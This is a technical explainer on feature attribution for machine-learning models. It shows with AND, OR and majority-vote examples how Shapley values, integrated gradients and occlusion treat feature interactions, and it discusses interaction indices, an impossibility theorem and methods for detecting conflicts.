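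The interaction on the Titanic is present in both probabilities and log-odds. In the example with odds multiplied by 20, each feature raises the probability whether or not the other is present, and only the size of the rise differs. On the Titanic, the direction differs too. Men in second class survived less often than men in other classes (7.8% compared with 20.8%), while boys in second class survived more often than other boys (91.7% compared with 31.9%). Log-odds rise whenever probabilities rise, so second class also goes with lower log-odds of survival for men and higher log-odds for boys.

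## AND, OR and a plain sum: three functions with the same complete scores

In the Titanic example, scores for single features had to divide an effect that belonged to age and class together. Three much simpler functions show how much information this can lose. Each has two features, which are either present (1) or absent (0). AND returns 1 if both are present, OR returns 1 if at least one is, and the average returns half the number of features present:

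| Features present | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Feature 2 only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input has both features and the baseline has neither, so all three outputs rise from 0 to 1. But if we remove feature 1 from the input, AND falls to 0, OR stays at 1 and the average falls to ½.

Despite this difference, each feature has a Shapley value of ½ in all three functions. In AND, a feature adds 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, which averages to ½. In OR, these two values are reversed, and in the average function a feature always adds ½.

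Any other complete method that treats the two features alike would give the same result. The features are interchangeable in all three functions, so their scores must be equal, and since they sum to 1, each score is ½.

Integrated gradients is one such method. It needs outputs for feature values between 0 and 1, so we can write AND as $x_1x_2$ and OR as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which match the table at all four combinations. On the line from the baseline to the input, both features equal $\alpha$, and the scores for feature 1 are

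$$\text{AND: } \int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac12, \qquad \text{OR: } \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac12, \qquad \text{average: } \int_0^1 \tfrac12 \, d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

The gradient grows along the line for AND and shrinks for OR, but its average is the same. (The larger of the two features would also represent OR. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, point out that integrated gradients is undefined for it here, because the two features are equal along the whole line and the function has a kink there.)

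Occlusion does separate the three functions:

| | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Occlusion total | 2 | 0 | 1 |

However, the occlusion scores for AND and OR don't sum to 1, the actual change in the output.

### Half the interaction or all of it

The two methods' totals can differ because occlusion counts the interaction between the features twice, while the Shapley values count it once. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the features' separate effects, and let $I$ be the interaction. Occlusion gives feature 1 a score of $s_1 + I$, the change from adding it second. The Shapley value averages this with $s_1$, the change from adding it first, which gives $s_1 + \tfrac12 I$. The same holds for feature 2. The Shapley values sum to $s_1 + s_2 + I$, which is the full change in the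 output, while the occlusion scores sum to $s_1 + s_2 + 2I$. The interaction is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average, so the occlusion totals are 2, 0 and 1.

With two features, we can work out the whole function from the occlusion scores and the outputs at the baseline and the input. We can't do this with the Shapley values, because they sum to the change in the output, so once we know that change and one score, the other adds no information. For example, Shapley values of ½ and ½ fit any interaction $I$, as long as each feature's separate effect is $(1-I)/2$.

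### Interactions among three or more features

To extend this to more features, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn split a function into what they call synergies. These are the parts from the proof by Biccari and colleagues, each of which appears only when a certain set of features is present. For a set $S$ the synergy is

$$\phi_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The synergy of a single feature is its separate effect, and the synergy of a pair is the interaction between the two features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for a given baseline, every function has exactly one decomposition into synergies. The Shapley value divides each synergy equally among the features in its set, while occlusion gives the whole synergy to each of those features.

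The following table applies this to AND, OR and a majority vote, which returns 1 if at least two of three features are present:

| Three features | Synergy of each feature | Synergy of each pair | Synergy of all three | Shapley value | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | ⅓ | 1 |
| OR | 1 | −1 | 1 | ⅓ | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | −2 | ⅓ | 0 |

The Shapley values are again the same for every function. In OR, for example, each feature gets 1 for itself, −½ from each of its two pairs and ⅓ from the set of three, for a total of ⅓. Giving up completeness is no longer enough to tell all the functions apart, as it was with two features. Occlusion gives OR and the majority vote the same scores, because removing one of three features changes neither output.

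Integrated gradients can divide a synergy unequally. For $x_1^2 x_2$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the gradients at the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the line between them are $2\alpha^2$ for feature 1 and $\alpha^2$ for feature 2. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives scores of ⅔ and ⅓. In general, each feature's share of a product of powers is proportional to its exponent. The Shapley value uses only the four combinations of baseline and input values, where $x_1^2x_2$ equals $x_1x_2$, so it gives ½ and ½.

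*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* uses the more extreme example $x_1^{100}x_2$ at (2, 2). The Shapley value gives each feature half of the output of $2^{101}$, while integrated gradients gives feature 1 a share of 100/101. The paper calls the equal split naive given the structure of the function. That criticism is reasonable if the features can vary continuously. If they can only be present or absent, $x_1^2$ and $x_1$ are the same, and the unequal split depends on outputs for inputs that never occur.

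Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that how a method divides products of powers determines its scores for every smooth function, provided that the method is linear and its scores for a smooth function are the limit of its scores for polynomial approximations. They don't claim that one division is best for every purpose.

### Giving interactions their own scores

The alternative is to leave the interaction undivided and list it separately:

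| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

The three functions now have different scores, and every row still sums to 1. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) describes positive interactions as synergy and negative ones as redundancy. The interaction is positive for AND, where each feature matters only when the other is present, and negative for OR, where either feature is enough on its own.

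We can't get this table by adding an interaction column to the Shapley values, because those values already include the interaction. With the added column, AND would have scores of ½, ½ and 1, which total 2.

The main drawback is the number of scores. A model with $d$ features has $2^d - 1$ non-empty feature sets, which is 1,023 for ten features. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs and about 79 million sets of up to five features. A classifier needs separate scores for each class. According to *TT-FSI* (2026), the exact formula for one common type of interaction score uses the output for all $2^d$ sets, which is more than a billion outputs for 30 features.

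One could list only single features and pairs, but their scores would then have to include the larger interactions. The Shapley-Taylor index scores features and pairs separately while preserving the total. When limited to pairs, it divides each synergy among three features equally among the three pairs. Each pair therefore scores ⅓ in the three-feature AND and 1 − ⅔ = ⅓ in the majority vote. Single features score 0 in both, so the two functions again have identical scores. The index mixes three-feature synergies into the pair scores, just as Shapley values mix pair synergies into the single-feature scores.

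#### Grouping features

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, reduce the number of scores by sorting the features into groups that don't overlap. Their detection method measures the interaction of every pair, once with the other features at their input values and once with them at the baseline. It then merges pairs that share a feature. A second method, ArchAttribute, scores each group $S$ by its whole effect when everything else stays at the baseline:

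$$r(S) = v(S) - v(\varnothing)$$

There cannot be more groups than features. The scores sum to the total change if no features in different groups interact. Tsang and colleagues merge only the few pairs of features that interact most strongly, so some interactions between groups may remain and the scores may not sum to the total change. iBreakDown avoids this problem by adding groups one after another, but its scores then depend on the order in which it adds them.

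ArchAttribute gives the pair a score of 1 for both AND and OR, so it separates them from the average but not from each other. Tsang and colleagues prefer the whole effect because the interaction alone can confuse readers. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a film review's rating by 0.8, and together lower it by 1. The interaction is −1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.6, so a reader who sees only that number might think the two words make the review more positive.

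Tsang and colleagues compared phrase scores for a sentiment classifier with human ratings of the same phrases. For the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores, the correlation was 0.84 for ArchAttribute, 0.74 for integrated gradients summed over the phrase, and 0.29 for the Shapley-Taylor index. These results support using a phrase's whole effect when readers want to know whether it is positive or negative. They are less informative about interactions, because people rated the phrase as a whole and the Shapley-Taylor index measures only the part of the effect that isn't additive.

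#### Searching for the largest interactions

More recent methods keep many separate interactions but look only for the important ones. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) hides random parts of an input, records the model's output each time, and fits gradient boosted trees to the results. It then extracts the interactions from the trees, and about 200 terms are enough to represent what the trees learned. This works because an interaction among many features usually comes with interactions among fewer of the same features, a pattern that trees learn easily.

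Faithfulness here is the share of the variation in the model's output that the scores can reproduce when different parts of the input are hidden. For both AND and OR on two features, the best possible sum of a constant and one score per feature has a faithfulness of ⅔. Adding a score for the pair of features raises it to 1.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four text and image datasets, some with inputs of several hundred words. They found it about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear model with one score per feature. It also needed only about a tenth as many runs of the model as SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions. LASSO's scores don't have to be complete, so the gain over LASSO shows the benefit of adding interactions rather than the harm done by completeness.

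In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also fit trees, but can correct for the difference between the trees and the model. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower error than ProxySPEX, previously the most accurate method with few runs of the model, and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the most accurate with many. The correction helps most with single features and pairs. For larger interactions it can make the estimates worse, because the random error grows quickly with the number of features. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30 features.

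### Interactions also cancel across classes

Neither problem has anything to do with the class zero-sum rule. In the made-up classifier with two features and three classes, the separate effects and the interaction are:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 alone | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
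| Column total | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The interaction sums to zero across classes because it adds two sets of class probabilities and subtracts two others, and each set sums to 1. Larger synergies also cancel, because half of their terms are added and half are subtracted. A table with interactions can therefore satisfy both class zero-sum and baseline completeness.

But a table can satisfy both rules and still hide the interaction. Consider a second classifier with these probabilities:

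| Features present | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Feature 1 only | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the second classifier the features don't interact, yet all six Shapley values are the same as in the first. If we remove feature 1, the probability of A falls to 0.5 in the first classifier and to 0.6 in the second. Class zero-sum can't be used to distinguish the two, because it involves only a feature's scores across classes, which are identical for both classifiers.

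### An impossibility theorem

Complete scores can also mislead when there are no interactions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study whether someone can use a feature's score to predict how the output will change if that feature changes a little. They consider methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores satisfy baseline completeness, with the baseline output averaged if there are several baseline inputs.
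- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose that someone sees a score and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of choosing the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when that one is true. Both are for the least favourable model that fits the description. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method,

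$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the score provides no guaranteed advantage over guessing. The proof constructs models that a score cannot tell apart:

1. Take a model that uses only one feature. Completeness and linearity then fix that feature's score as the output on the input minus the average output over the baseline.
2. Give the model any behaviour you like near the input.
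3. Further away, bend the function until the average over the baseline produces the score you want.

Any score is therefore compatible with any behaviour near the input. For example, let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the input and keeps rising. Another's rises from 0 to 0.7 at $x = 0.8$, then falls to 0.5 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling. The feature scores 0.5 in both models, but a small increase in it raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

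The theorem needs a class of models rich enough to include functions with the chosen behaviour near the input and two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. Linear models don't meet this condition, and their scores do show how the output will change. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood of the input. The proof is for continuous features, so it doesn't directly cover AND and OR with features that are only present or absent.

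This is a worst-case result, and the functions that trained networks learn may be less extreme. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider an average case, with models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of these models. In their main text, they assume only that the average of $x^n$ over the baseline lies between ½ and 1, which isn't enough to guarantee this. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.8, the sign is wrong for only about 2% of models. The result holds for $n = 2$ if the baseline also has an average of zero.

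#### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five datasets of tabular data and three of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and computed scores for 20 test examples per network. They then asked two questions about individual features:

- Does increasing the feature raise the output more than decreasing it does?
- Does changing the feature affect the output more than it does in 80% of comparison cases?

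To find the true answers, they changed the feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and ran the network on 20 values.

The results are given as curves rather than as a single number per method. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

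The image results are weaker evidence against complete scores because methods that aren't complete failed too, and because each feature was a single pixel, which may have little effect by itself. More generally, the experiments test whether scores predict the effect of a small change rather than whether they sensibly divide the total change from the baseline, which is what completeness is for.

#### What remains possible

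The theorem doesn't rule out explanations of local behaviour. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, one can run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the features do. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. The test detects a real effect with a probability above 90% and never reports one where none exists. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% probability of detection after five runs, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

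Four runs, one for each possible input, completely determine AND or OR. Calculating the Shapley values requires the same four outputs, so the information about the interaction is available before averaging removes it.

### The case for completeness

Completeness still has two advantages. The first is that it fixes the scale of the scores. If we doubled every Shapley value, the scores would still satisfy symmetry, additivity and the dummy axiom, but not completeness. However, occlusion scores also have a definite scale, since each is the change in output from removing one feature. This is therefore a reason to have some rule that fixes the scale, but not necessarily completeness.

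The stronger argument for completeness is that the scores account for the whole change in the output. Occlusion gives both features of OR a score of 0, so a reader might conclude that neither mattered, although removing both would change the output to 0. Suppose two symptoms are each enough for a classifier to diagnose an infection. A doctor who sees two scores of 0 couldn't tell what the diagnosis was based on, while scores of ½ and ½ would at least identify the right symptoms.

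This protection fails when the total change is zero. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that returns $\text{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$, where feature 1 is chest pain and feature 2 is pain that gets worse with breathing. Chest pain alone gives an output of 0.9, but with both features the output is 0, the same as at the baseline. Integrated gradients gives both features a score of 0, which satisfies completeness but hides that one symptom cancelled the other. The Shapley values, 0.45 and −0.45, are also complete and show the conflict.

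Dejl and colleagues estimate that gradient-based methods miss conflicts in an average of 49% of the neurons in the simple feed-forward networks they examined. Their method, CAFE, is complete but keeps each feature's positive and negative influences separate so they can't cancel out.
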